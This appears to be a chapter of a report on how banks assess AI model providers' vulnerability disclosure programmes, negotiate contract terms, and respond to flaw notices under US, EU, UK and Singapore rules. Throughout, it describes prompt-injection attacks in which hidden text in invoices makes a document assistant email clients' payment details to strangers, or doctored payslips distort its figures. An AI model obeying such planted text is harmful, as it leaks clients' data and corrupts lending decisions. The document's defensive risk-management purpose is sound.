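The Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies published joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023. It covers a relationship from planning to termination, in stages much like the Basel Committee's. Such guidance does not have the force of law in the US. Examiners can't cite a bank for violating it, but they can act against practices that are unsafe or break a binding rule.

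Under the 2023 guidance, due diligence may include finding out whether a supplier keeps up with threats and vulnerabilities and has enough experience in dealing with them. The agencies also see value in knowing the results of vulnerability and penetration tests that the supplier arranges, and whether the supplier fixed what they found. Reports from outsiders would give the same kinds of evidence, often about flaws that those tests had missed, but the guidance doesn't cover such reports.

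Since 2022, a binding US rule has required companies that provide certain services to banks to tell affected banks as soon as possible about a computer-security incident that disrupts, or is likely to disrupt, those services for four hours or more. The rule covers services subject to the Bank Service Company Act, a 1962 law that lets regulators examine work that suppliers do for banks. Whether that law covers answering prompts for a bank's staff depends on what the model does. A flaw that leaks data without interrupting a service would not obviously count as a four-hour disruption.

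On 17 April 2026, US regulators updated their guidance on model risk, which covers how a bank validates a model and keeps checking that it works. The update excludes generative and agentic AI, so it applies to a conventional credit-scoring model but not to the document assistant. A US bank that has to retest the assistant after its provider changes the underlying model must therefore rely on the guidance on third parties and its general duty to operate safely. Some banks may prefer the freedom this gives them, since validation methods designed for a fixed scoring formula don't suit a model that writes prose.

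The voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework sets out 230 control objectives for US institutions. Such a long list can help a small bank that has no AI specialists. But even an objective about vulnerability reports would bind a model provider only if the provider agreed to it in a contract with the bank.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would have institutions keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls throughout its life, including to third-party AI. Unlike MAS's notices, its guidelines aren't law, but MAS considers how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risks. As elsewhere, a supplier's disclosure programme is relevant evidence, although the proposed guidelines don't mention it.

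MAS has been more explicit about outside reports on institutions' own systems. Its 2021 technology risk guidelines say an institution may consider running a bug bounty to find weaknesses in them. A supervisor that sees value in outside testing of a bank's systems could easily ask whether the bank's model provider also invites it.

### The suppliers that supervisors oversee directly

The EU and the UK have both created regimes for suppliers whose failure could harm the financial system. The European supervisory authorities published the EU's first list under DORA in November 2025, naming 19 companies. The UK Treasury designated its first four suppliers with effect from 13 July 2026: the cloud companies of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Oracle's UK company. On 17 November it added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three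 more firms as critical third parties*).

Some foundation model developers are therefore under oversight, but through their cloud businesses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have companies on the EU's first list as well. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that list or among the first four companies designated in the UK. The House of Commons Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations and said the government might need to consider designating specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

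Regulators' powers depend on which legal entity the Treasury designates. It designated Google Cloud EMEA Limited, and its announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), limits oversight to the systemic services that a company provides to the financial sector. A bank that rents Gemini through Google Cloud at least has a contract with an overseen group, though it would have to find out whether the hosted model counts as a systemic service. If the bank rents Claude through Amazon, the regulators can ask Amazon how it manages its dependence on Anthropic, but that doesn't give them the same powers over Anthropic.

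Designation as a critical third party would mainly improve communication for a UK model provider's customers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that designated companies must manage risks to their critical services and communicate openly and promptly with regulators and the firms that rely on them, particularly during major incidents. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* explains that they must also follow six fundamental rules, similar to the high-level principles for regulated firms. The regulators can gather information and enforce rules, so if OpenAI had been designated when Radware reported ZombieAgent, they could have asked what it was doing during the 81 days before the fix.

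The announcement mentions no public reporting channel, safe harbour or deadline for fixing a flaw. The regime it describes is about resilience, chiefly whether services keep running and how fast they recover. The statutory test has the same emphasis. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Confidence might well suffer if many banks leaked data through the same model, but not if a flaw made one lending assistant accept forged payslips.

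In the EU, the overseers of a critical supplier can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations, including on how it rolls out patches and other security measures. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow a recommendation or explain why not. It can be fined for withholding information or obstructing the overseers, but not for refusing a recommendation. Fines can reach 1% of average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months, so a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion would face up to €1 million a day. As a last resort, national authorities can require institutions to suspend their use of the supplier, which would hurt the supplier but could also leave banks without a service they need.

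### Whether providers should have direct duties

Opinions differ on whether supervisors should place more duties directly on model providers. Supporters point to banks' weak bargaining position. According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few cloud and other critical suppliers could increase risks to financial stability without more direct oversight. Model providers present much the same problem. A large bank may be able to negotiate a clause on vulnerability notices, but a building society with 200 employees will probably get the standard terms. Threatening to switch gives it little leverage if other providers offer the same terms.

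Lack of information is an even bigger difficulty than lack of bargaining power. A bank can test an assistant before using it, but it can't see the provider's queue of unread vulnerability reports. This makes it hard to fulfil DORA's duty to verify whether a supplier reports critical vulnerabilities, because a bank that receives no reports can't tell whether the provider has none to pass on or is withholding them.

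Some risks also arise only when many banks use the same model. In its response to the FSB's consultation, AI Standards Lab noted that the FSB treats vendors' unannounced updates as a transparency problem, and warned that simultaneous updates could cause many institutions to fail in the same way. Each bank might have tested the old version thoroughly and still be unable to see that its competitors were about to make the same error at the same time. When discussing contaminated data from vendors, AI Standards Lab called checks by individual institutions "necessary but structurally insufficient", which seems right for hosted models as well.

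The opposing argument is that existing rules already cover AI suppliers because they apply to any technology. The FSB's June text gives this some support, because it has institutions start from existing technology-neutral guidance on third-party risk and adapt it to AI. DORA's technical standards are good evidence for this view because they cover whether a supplier deals with vulnerabilities and tells its customers, even though they have no specific provisions on foundation models. A rule written around the models of 2024 might be much less useful by now.

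Detailed guidance on AI can go out of date in months. The FSB proposed treating AI as "synthetic employees" in June and dropped the proposal in October. The idea may have been poor from the start, and the consultation worked as it should. But a supervisor that had made it a binding rule in June would have had to start changing the rule before most banks had complied.

Opponents can also argue that direct oversight may make banks less careful. The FCA insists that the UK regime does not replace firms' own responsibility for due diligence and contingency planning, which suggests that it recognises this risk. Financial supervisors may also lack the right expertise. They know a lot about payments and lending, but a model provider also serves hospitals, schools and software companies, and an order to change a model for banks could affect all of them.

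These objections are strong against rules on how to build or repair a model, but much weaker against a duty to tell business customers about a serious flaw. That duty doesn't depend on how a model works, and the EU already imposes a similar one on makers of connected products once someone exploits a vulnerability. The duty would also give the building society the same notice as the large bank. If no fix were ready, the first notice could contain only a protective step.

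The UK government may be moving towards broader powers outside the financial regime. A critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Inspections could show the government how a provider handles flaws, but a bank would benefit only if someone passed the findings on to it.

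## Judging a provider's programme and writing it into the contract

A bank has the most influence over a model provider before it signs, while it can still choose another provider. It should first work out who can fix the model, then read that company's disclosure policy, ask for evidence that the programme works, and test the contact for reporting vulnerabilities. It should then record what is missing and decide whether a contract term or a safeguard of its own can make up for it. These checks fit into ordinary due diligence, so few of them need a new department. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to make clear that firms can reuse their existing third-party risk frameworks for AI.

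### Finding the company that can fix the model

The company that bills the bank often can't fix the AI model. A shared responsibility model, which divides security tasks between a customer and its suppliers, helps the bank find out who can. The FSB cites one from CMORG, a UK forum where authorities and financial firms work on resilience, as an example of an AI tool made for the financial sector. The *Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has five layers, including the AI platform and the model supply chain. It treats finished software, rented platforms and rented infrastructure separately.

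For a document assistant that a bank builds on a model rented through a cloud service, the division might look like this.

| Part of the assistant | Who can change it | Whose policy to read |
|---|---|---|
| The model's tendency to obey hidden text | Model developer | The developer's |
| Log-in and storage | Cloud company | The cloud company's |
| Search function that picks documents | Bank | The bank's own |
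| Permission to send email | Bank | The bank's own |
| Filter that comes with the model | Developer or cloud company | Unclear until the bank asks |

The bank should settle the last row before signing, because each company could reasonably assume that the other maintains the filter.

The FSB describes large banks that sort AI from outside suppliers by whether they customise the model, use it as supplied, or receive it inside a wider product. Customising a model can delay fixes, because the developer's repaired release won't include any fine-tuning (further training) the bank has done on its own examples. The bank may have to repeat the fine-tuning, and then its tests, before it can switch.

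A software company may refuse to say which model its product uses. *Building AI for the Financial Sector*, a 2025 paper from the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), tells vendors that financial institutions need this kind of information to assess their supply chains. Without it, the bank doesn't know whose vulnerability disclosure policy to read and can't complete the assessment.

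### Asking for evidence

A bank can judge a policy most easily by considering the flaws that would hurt it most. For the document assistant, these include leaking one client's information to another and letting an invoice make it email payment details to a stranger. For each flaw, the bank checks whether the provider would accept a report and whether anyone would then tell the bank.

It then asks for figures. Imagine that two fictional providers, Larch and Rowan, give a bank these numbers for the past year.

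| | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 900 | 240 |
| Median acknowledgment | 1 day | 3 days |
| Slowest acknowledgment | 4 days | 12 days |
| Flaws fixed | 60 | 50 |
| Median time to fix | 21 days | 38 days |
| Slowest fix | 95 days | 160 days |
| Confirmed flaws still open | 6 | 14 |
| Reports rejected | 834 (93%) | 176 (73%) |

Larch looks better on almost every line. It rejects a larger share of reports, but that could be because it receives many machine-written ones, so the bank asks why the reports were rejected. Larch rejected 700 because they showed no real flaw and 94 because they were duplicates. The other 40 described prompt injections that worked, but Larch's policy excludes prompt injection.

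That exclusion also makes Larch look faster. Had Larch accepted the 40 reports and fixed those flaws, it would have counted 100 fixes instead of 60. If those 40 fixes had all taken longer than most of the ordinary ones, its median would have moved from about the 30th-fastest ordinary fix to about the 50th. If the 50th took 44 days, Larch would have been slower than Rowan, which accepts prompt injection reports.

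Medians can also hide a backlog, because providers usually calculate them from closed cases. A provider that fixed 10 flaws in 10 days each, and left 15 others open for more than 200 days, could truthfully report a median of 10 days. Across all 25 flaws, the median time open is over 200 days. The bank should ask how old the open cases are.

FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats, published 18 questions for suppliers in its 2026 *Sector Risk Advisory*, along with signs of a strong answer and red flags. One question is how the supplier has adapted to faster attacks. A good supplier gives repair times for critical vulnerabilities in hours or days, while a fixed monthly or quarterly patching cycle is a red flag. FS-ISAC leaves this guidance out of the questionnaire that suppliers receive so that they can't copy the right answers.

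The questions are about how suppliers find and fix vulnerabilities now that AI has made both faster. None covers whether a supplier accepts reports from outsiders or warns its customers, so a bank has to add questions on both. The bank should also ask for recent advisories, including one about a flaw that the provider was slow to fix. A young company that receives only five reports a year has too few for a meaningful median, so it can describe each one instead.

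### Why a count of published flaws is ambiguous

Counting the flaws each provider has published is a poor substitute for asking these questions, because the count depends on how many flaws exist, what share of them people find, and what share of those the provider publishes. Suppose one provider's products have 200 flaws, people find 10% of them, and the provider publishes a quarter of those, or five. Another provider's products have 100 flaws, people find 60% of them, and the provider publishes 90% of those, or 54. A bank that compared only the published counts would rate the second provider about eleven times worse, even though its products have half as many flaws.

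A high count of published flaws can still be a bad sign. If four in a row have the same cause, the provider is probably fixing individual attacks and leaving the underlying weakness in place. The bank can also check who found the flaws, because the provider's own testing may be weak if outsiders found nearly all of them. A provider that has published no flaws should be able to explain whether it received no reports, confirmed no flaws or does not usually publish them.

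### Testing the contact

The bank can test a provider's reporting channel by sending a real question, such as whether the provider accepts reports of prompt injection through the API and where to send them. It then records how long it takes to get an answer from a person who understood the question. The bank shouldn't report an invented flaw, because triage staff would waste hours on it.

One message is a small sample, so it is worth sending a second on a Friday evening. Larch answers both within a day and says clearly that prompt injection is out of scope. Rowan takes two days to answer the first and four to answer the second, but it gives the right address and explains how it warns customers.

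### Two providers on one scorecard

Many banks turn such findings into a score. The points below are for the document assistant.

| Criterion | Available | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel is easy to find and staff answer | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Safe harbour | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Rewards and credit | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Acknowledgment and triage times | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Fix times and backlog | 20 | 17 | 12 |
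| Figures supplied on request | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Prompt injection in scope | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Notice of flaws to customers | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| **Total** | **100** | **69** | **64** |

Larch wins by five points, although it would reject a report of the invoice attack and wouldn't tell the bank about any flaw it did accept. Its generous bounty made up for some of the missing points, even though paying researchers doesn't warn the bank about flaws.

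Even with different weights, a provider could score well and still reject the report that matters most to this bank. If the bank doubled the points for the last two criteria, the maximum would become 125, Larch would get 55% and Rowan would get 68%. A third provider that excluded prompt injection but was perfect in every other respect would get 84%.

For an important use, the bank needs a few requirements that a provider either passes or fails. Three would do for the document assistant:

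- The company that can fix the model accepts reports of prompt injections that leak data or trigger actions.
- The bank will hear about serious flaws early enough to protect itself.
- The bank can switch off the assistant's email without waiting for the provider.

Rowan passes if its service meets the third pass-or-fail requirement. Larch fails the first two, so its 69 points no longer matter. If the bank only wanted a tool to suggest advertising slogans, with no access to files or email, it could drop these requirements and reasonably choose Larch.

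The list of requirements has to stay short. If a typical provider had an 80% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, about half of providers would meet every requirement on a list of three, but only 11% would do so on a list of ten. A bank that rejects almost every provider will soon start granting exceptions, and the requirements will then have little effect.

### Recording gaps and deciding what can fill them

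Even Rowan leaves gaps, and the bank needs a consistent way to deal with them. Project MindForge, a consortium led by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) that includes DBS, HSBC, AWS and Google Cloud, has published a handbook on managing AI risk. According to an article in Fintech News Singapore, the handbook covers what a bank can accept when a supplier won't disclose enough, which may be an indemnity, an outside expert's attestation, or the bank's own tests. The article recommends a one-page policy stating what information the bank requires, which substitutes it will accept, and who approves a product when the disclosure is incomplete.

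The substitutes do different jobs, and each leaves some risk.

| Gap | What could fill it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No notice to customers | A contract term; approval of emails to unknown addresses | Leaks on the provider's servers, if it refuses the term |
| Prompt injection out of scope | The bank's own monthly attacks on its assistant | Attacks that outsiders know and the bank doesn't |
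| No fix times | A switch for email and file access | Lost functions while the flaw stays open |
| No figures about the programme | An outside auditor's report | Anything that gets worse after the audit |
| Losses from a leak | An indemnity | Customers who leave anyway |

The handbook also includes a template called the AI Card, which suppliers fill in to describe a model, its intended use and technical limits, its training data and how customers can monitor it. Banks are free to adapt the template and could add fields for the address for reporting flaws, the kinds of flaw the provider accepts, how the provider tells customers about them, and any known flaw it doesn't plan to fix. The last field would be especially useful because the bank could design its safeguards to account for those flaws.

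Once the gaps are listed on one page, the bank can approve the model, approve it with conditions, limit it to less important work, or refuse it. Someone senior should sign to accept any gap that nothing else covers, and the record should include a date for reviewing the gap.

### Turning promises into duties

Unlike a public policy, a negotiated contract can't change without the bank's agreement. The wordings below show how a bank could turn common promises into duties. The periods are starting points for negotiation.

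| Subject | Possible contract term |
|---|---|
| Notice of flaws | "You will tell our named contact about a serious flaw within 72 hours of confirming it, or ten days after receiving the report if you have not yet ruled it out." |
| Notice of model changes | "You will give 30 days' notice before changing or retiring the release we use. For an urgent security fix, you will tell us when you install it." |
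| Fix times | "You will mitigate critical flaws within 14 days, and resolve them or explain in writing within 90." |
| Permission to test | "We may attack our own deployment, including with prompt injection, and you will not suspend our account for it." |
| Incidents | "You will keep our logs for 180 days and send them to us within 24 hours of a request." |
| Fourth parties | "You will obtain the same notices from your model supplier and forward them within 24 hours." |
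| Exit | "If you miss two critical deadlines in a year, we may leave without charge, and you will keep the service running for 90 days." |

The first term includes a ten-day limit because the provider decides when it has confirmed a flaw. If a report went unopened for 60 days, a term that required only notice within 72 hours of confirmation would not oblige the provider to tell the bank until day 63 at the earliest.

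The contract also has to define "flaw". If it uses the word "vulnerability" and leaves the meaning to the provider's policy, Larch could reject prompt injection reports and have no obligation to the bank over them. A better definition covers anything that could expose the bank's data, make the model act without permission, or let an outsider distort its answers, so it would include the doctored payslip.

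Fix times are hard to negotiate, but the bank has a good argument for them. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports CMORG's view that firms may need to cut repair times from weeks to days because attackers now exploit vulnerabilities sooner. The term above asks only for mitigation within 14 days, which answers the provider's objection that nobody can promise to retrain a model in days. FS-ISAC warns that suppliers may pass on the cost of faster vulnerability work, so the bank should expect to pay something for a firm deadline.

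The contract needs a separate term for model changes because a provider can alter a model without fixing any flaw. AFME also asks vendors to release AI features separately from unrelated changes, and to let customers turn them on or off for particular users or groups. It wrote these requests for new AI features, but they help with security too, because a bank can disable the risky part of a product within minutes of a warning and keep the rest.

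Notices also slow down as they move along the supply chain. If the model provider has 72 hours to tell the cloud company, the cloud company has 24 hours to tell a software company, and the software company has 24 hours to tell the bank, the bank can wait five days even when everyone meets their deadline. It is worth asking the model provider to add the bank to its mailing list, even if the two have no contract.

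The contract should also name the parties with whom the bank may share what it learns. Otherwise, a strict confidentiality clause could stop the bank from passing a vulnerability notice to its supervisor, its auditor or another supplier whose product uses the same model.

Financial remedies protect a bank less than they appear to. If a provider that charges £20,000 a month gives back 10% for a missed deadline, the bank gets £2,000, which is less than one day's investigation of a leak would cost. Indemnities can be larger but often cover other risks. National Law Review recommends one for claims that a model or its output infringes other people's rights, such as copyright. The contract would need separate wording to cover a stolen loan file.

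### What different buyers can get

A model provider won't sign these terms with everyone. The table gives a rough judgment of what each kind of buyer can expect.

| Term | Large bank buying direct | Small bank buying direct | Buyer through a cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of flaws | Negotiable | Standard notices | Negotiable with the cloud company, for what it knows |
| Notice of model changes | Negotiable | Published dates | Published dates |
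| Fix times | Mitigation, perhaps | Unlikely | Possible for the platform, unlikely for the model |
| Permission to test | Negotiable | What the public policy allows | Needs both companies' agreement |
| Help in incidents | Negotiable | Mostly where the law requires it | From the cloud company |
| Terms for fourth parties | Sometimes | Unlikely | Depends on the cloud company's deal with the developer |
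| Exit | Negotiable | Often easy on paper | Easiest if the service offers several models |

Banks' dependence on the same few companies weakens their negotiating position. PYMNTS reported that 76% of financial institutions surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026 relied on OpenAI. At a workshop described by OSFI, Canada's financial supervisor, participants generally agreed that institutions should choose their AI suppliers for themselves, since there are few suppliers and switching is difficult. A bank can credibly threaten to leave only if it has tested a replacement. Keeping a second model ready is expensive, but it gives the bank some bargaining power as well as a backup.

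Fintech News Singapore is more optimistic and expects most vendors to accept a clause requiring notice of AI changes if a customer asks. That is plausible for a software company selling to a few hundred banks, but less so for a model provider with thousands of business customers on standard terms. Asking for notice of an unfixed flaw is also much more sensitive than asking for notice of a new feature.

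Many institutions also need to amend old contracts. Moyad and Johnson (2024), in *Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Sector*, told the US Treasury that contracts, particularly those that renew automatically, often had no terms on AI. They found that some institutions struggled to get timely notice of whether their suppliers used AI at all. A small bank's best chance to raise these issues is at renewal, because the supplier wants it to sign.

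Regulation can give a bank a reason to ask for better terms and a deadline for getting them. MAS issued its final AI guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Institutions will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver even if another company developed or runs it, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) explains. A bank in Singapore can therefore tell a supplier that it needs better terms by October 2027. In the EU, Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) tells suppliers to expect contract demands in proportion to the risk. A bank will be more persuasive if it asks for strict terms only on its lending assistant and accepts standard ones for the slogan tool.

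When choosing a provider, a small bank that can't negotiate should give more weight than a large bank does to what the provider already promises every customer, because the small bank will probably get nothing else.

### Sharing the work with other banks

If 30 banks share a £150,000 audit of the same provider, each pays £5,000. The auditor can also inspect the provider's queue of reports, which no questionnaire allows. If the provider had left 10% of reports unanswered, an auditor who checked 30 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. But the audit covers only the provider's systems, so each bank still has to check its own assistant's permissions and filters.

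Common questionnaires save work for both banks and providers. A provider that answers one good form for 200 banks has time to answer it properly, and small banks receive the same information as large ones. BizTech's *Financial Services Works Toward Common AI Controls for Streamlined Compliance* (2025) describes an initiative by financial institutions, AWS, Microsoft, Google and Red Hat to write shared controls that software can read, which might eventually let banks compare providers' answers automatically. ITFA's *FCCI Technology Operationalisation Guidelines* (2025) include a questionnaire and a list of requirements for vendors, with more emphasis on managing model risk.

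With so many templates, a provider may still receive five forms with slightly different questions. Shared forms also tend to end up with questions that every supplier can answer comfortably. FS-ISAC itself warns that standard questionnaires and one-off assessments may not show whether a vendor can cope as people find vulnerabilities faster. Banks could learn more from the forms by agreeing to request the same few figures every quarter, such as how long the slowest fix took and the age of the oldest open case.

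### Whether contracts and certificates are enough

Some banks with good contracts will wonder why a public disclosure programme matters. A bank could reasonably prefer a provider with strong private terms and no public programme to one with a well-known bounty and no duty to its customers. A contract binds the provider, while a public policy mostly doesn't. Certificates come from independent auditors, and a pooled audit can examine the provider in more depth.

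A provider can only warn a bank about flaws it knows of. Radware, which found ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, wasn't acting for a bank and had no obligation to any. If OpenAI had offered no way to report the flaws, even a well-written notice clause wouldn't have produced a warning until someone else found them, possibly by exploiting them. Providers also find flaws themselves, as OpenAI did with its automated attacker, but outsiders find different ones, and a bank benefits from both.

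Certificates have a narrower purpose. A company can pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and still have a model that follows instructions hidden in text. *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, describes a test closer to what a bank needs, in which outside assessors choose their own methods and try to get past a model's safeguards. Such a test still involves a limited number of people for a limited time. If two hired assessors each had a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, there would be a 36% chance that at least one found it, compared with 92% for 500 outsiders who each had a 0.5% chance. The real advantage is smaller because outsiders often try the same things, but they also keep looking after the assessment ends.

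The objection is stronger for a model that a supplier builds for one bank and connects to nothing public. Few outsiders could reach it, so hired testers and a private reporting address may well be enough. For a model that thousands of companies use, a bank with an important application should insist on both a working channel for outsiders to report flaws and a contractual right to be told what they report. A small bank that can get only the channel still benefits when the provider fixes a reported flaw for everyone.

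## Acting on a provider's notice, and reporting a flaw found in-house

A bank with a contractual right to hear about flaws still has to act on each notice. It finds every use of the affected model, judges how exposed each one is, restricts or switches off the dangerous ones, searches its logs for attacks, installs the fix, tests the repaired model, and records any risk that remains. Banks already do much of this when a software company announces a flaw. But a bank can rarely patch a model itself, so it depends more on the steps that come before the fix.

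### From the notice to a closed case

The work starts with the bank's AI inventory, a list of every place it uses a model. Each entry should give the model's developer and release, the data it can read, the actions it can take, and someone who can switch it off. FS-ISAC's *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* recommends a real-time inventory of systems and their dependencies, so that an institution can make decisions the same day. Vendors' products are the hard part. If a fraud tool's entry reads only "uses AI", the bank has to ask the vendor which model is inside and should treat the tool as affected until it gets an answer.

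The bank then ranks the affected uses. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the FCA asks whether firms can rank flaws by how easily attackers could exploit them, how exposed the system is, whether the flaw combines with others, what safeguards exist, and which business service would suffer. For a model, the ranking depends largely on what data it can read and what actions it can take. Suppose a notice about the hidden-text attack names a model that the bank uses in three places.

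| Use | Data it reads | What it can do | Service at stake | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document assistant | Invoices and loan files | Send email | Lending and supplier payments | Turn off email within the hour |
| Vendor's fraud tool | Transactions and customers' messages | Freeze accounts | Fraud prevention | Have staff approve every freeze |
| Slogan generator | Nothing from outside | Write text | Marketing | Leave it running |

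Switching everything off would be a mistake. If the fraud tool stops £40,000 of fraud a day, ten days without it would cost £400,000. If the flaw has a 1% chance each day of causing a £500,000 loss, leaving the tool on for those ten days would cost about £50,000 on average, and staff approval would reduce that. Switching off the assistant's email is a much easier decision, because employees can write their own messages for a few weeks.

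Someone needs the authority to make these decisions outside working hours. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that a bank must assign that authority before an incident, since a model can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices. FS-ISAC also recommends automatic containment, such as isolating a system or revoking its credentials, under conditions agreed in advance. For the document assistant, the rule could be to disable its email immediately if a notice describes a flaw that lets outsiders trigger actions, and to let the lending department contest the decision the next morning.

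Before searching the logs, the bank should copy them and ask the provider to keep its own, which the provider may otherwise delete after a month. Staff can look for theft fairly mechanically by listing every email the assistant sent soon after opening an outside document and checking the addresses. Altered answers are harder to find. A payslip that made the model double an applicant's income would leave a wrong figure in the loan file but no suspicious email. The bank would have to compare the assistant's summaries with the original documents, starting with the largest loans. It could also scan stored PDFs for text in the same colour as the page.

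When the fix arrives, the bank tests the model again before relying on it. FS-ISAC wants institutions to automate the testing of every change. Automated testing is harder for a model that writes summaries than for a payments program, but a bank could keep 500 loan files with known figures and run them through each new release overnight.

Some risk will often remain, and the bank should record the risk, the safeguard, who accepts the risk and when that acceptance expires. An entry might read: "The model may still follow instructions in hidden text. It can email only addresses in our records. The head of lending accepts this until 30 September." FS-ISAC tells members to eliminate long-standing exceptions of this kind where a patch exists, and not to assume that compensating controls are enough. A model flaw may have no patch, which makes the expiry date more important because someone then has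 to review the risk.

### The same flaw with early and late notice

In this imaginary example, set in 2027, a researcher reports the hidden-text attack to the provider on 1 March. The bank has pinned its release of the model and runs the email function itself, so the provider can't protect the bank until a retrained release is ready. The provider does the same work in both versions of the example, but it tells the bank on 10 March in one and six weeks later in the other.

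| Date | Day | Prompt notice | Late notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | Researcher reports the attack | Same |
| 3 March | 2 | Provider acknowledges the report | Same |
| 8 March | 7 | Provider reproduces the attack | Same |
| 10 March | 9 | Provider tells the bank, which turns off email | Bank hears nothing |
| 12 March | 11 | Bank finishes its log search and finds no attack | Bank hears nothing |
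| 2 April | 32 | A poisoned invoice arrives, but the assistant can't send email | The same invoice makes the assistant email 1,200 clients' payment details to a stranger |
| 21 April | 51 | Bank has its tests for the new release ready | Provider tells the bank, which turns off email and discovers the theft |
| 20 May | 80 | Provider issues the retrained release | Same |
| 3 June | 94 | Bank finishes testing, installs the release, restores email and closes the case | Bank is still testing |
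| 1 July | 122 | Case already closed | Bank finishes testing, installs the release, restores email and closes the case |

The bank is exposed to theft by email for nine days after the researcher's report if notice is prompt, and for 51 days if it is late. Late notice also delays closing the case by four weeks, because the people who would have prepared the tests spend late April and May dealing with the theft.

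A prompt notice helps much less if the bank only waits for the fix. If the bank had left email on until the new release passed its tests, it would have been exposed for 94 days, even though it was notified on day 9. If an attacker had a 1% chance of success each day, the chance of at least one theft would be about 9% over nine days, 40% over 51 and 61% over 94. The daily risk probably rises over time as more people learn of the attack.

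The delay also destroys evidence. If the provider keeps logs for 30 days, a search on 10 March reaches back to 8 February, before anyone reported the flaw. A search on 21 April reaches back only to 22 March, so the first three weeks after the report are missing. The bank would find the theft of 2 April in the provider's logs but couldn't use them to rule out an earlier one.

### When a flaw becomes a reportable incident

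If the provider gives prompt notice, the bank probably has no incident that it must report, because nothing is stolen when the poisoned invoice arrives. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2026), a potential event that neither disrupts a service nor loses an outside user's data is a near miss, which falls outside the UK's new reporting rules. The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) takes the same position, but tells firms to consider whether the regulator would still reasonably expect to hear about the event through their usual supervisory contact.

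An EU bank may voluntarily report a significant cyber threat. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets out the contents of such a report, including the possible effect on clients, the steps the bank took to prevent harm, and the criteria for a major incident that the threat would have met if it had materialised.

If the provider notifies the bank only after data has left it, the bank already has an incident. Whether and when the bank must tell a supervisor depends on where it operates.

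| Rule | What triggers a report | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's DORA | A major ICT-related incident | Four hours after the bank classifies it as major, and at most 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it | Within 72 hours of the first; a final one within a month after that |
| US federal rule | A "notification incident", usually a serious disruption | 36 hours after the bank determines that one has occurred | None set |
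| New York's cybersecurity regulation, as amended in 2023 | A cybersecurity incident that meets the regulation's tests, including one at a supplier | 72 hours after the bank determines that one has occurred | Updates when the facts change |
| UK, before 18 March 2027 | Matters the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about | No general limit in hours; four hours for payment providers | As the regulators ask |
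| UK, from 18 March 2027 | An incident that puts consumers, the firm or the market at serious risk | 24 hours after the firm decides it meets a threshold; four hours after detection for payment providers | Updates, then final details within 30 working days of resolution, or 60 in complex cases |

If an EU bank takes more than 24 hours to classify an incident as major, it must submit its first report within four hours of classifying it. When a deadline falls on a weekend, some smaller financial firms can wait until noon on the next working day, but the European Commission doesn't allow banks this delay for the first two reports. New York's regulation covers banks and insurers that the state licenses, and they should check for amendments since 2023.

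Suppose the bank discovers the theft at 14:00 on Wednesday 21 April and decides at 18:00 that it meets every threshold. Ignoring time zones, its DORA notification is due by 22:00 that evening, its UK report by 18:00 on Thursday, its US federal one by 06:00 on Friday, and its New York one by 18:00 on Saturday. None of these deadlines runs from the theft, so the bank can meet them all even though supervisors hear at least 19 days after it happened. The FCA's *Operational incident and third party reporting* (2026) notes that many of the incidents firms report originate at third parties, so when suppliers tell firms late, supervisors often hear late too.

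The theft might not meet the US federal threshold for reporting within 36 hours. That limit comes from the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers*, and the Federal Reserve's text still contained it in February 2026. The FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) defines notification incidents to include disruption that would cause a material loss of revenue or threaten US financial stability. National Law Review's examples include hacking that disables banking operations for an extended period and ransomware that encrypts a core banking system. A quiet theft of 1,200 clients' payment details resembles neither, although personal data laws may still require the bank to report it.

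The UK definition is broader because it covers the authenticity and integrity of outside users' data as well as its confidentiality. The Prudential Regulation Authority lists data "becoming inaccurate or incomplete" among the problems. Doctored payslips that doubled applicants' incomes could therefore be an operational incident even if no data leaked. The bank would have to report the incident if the bad loans threatened its soundness.

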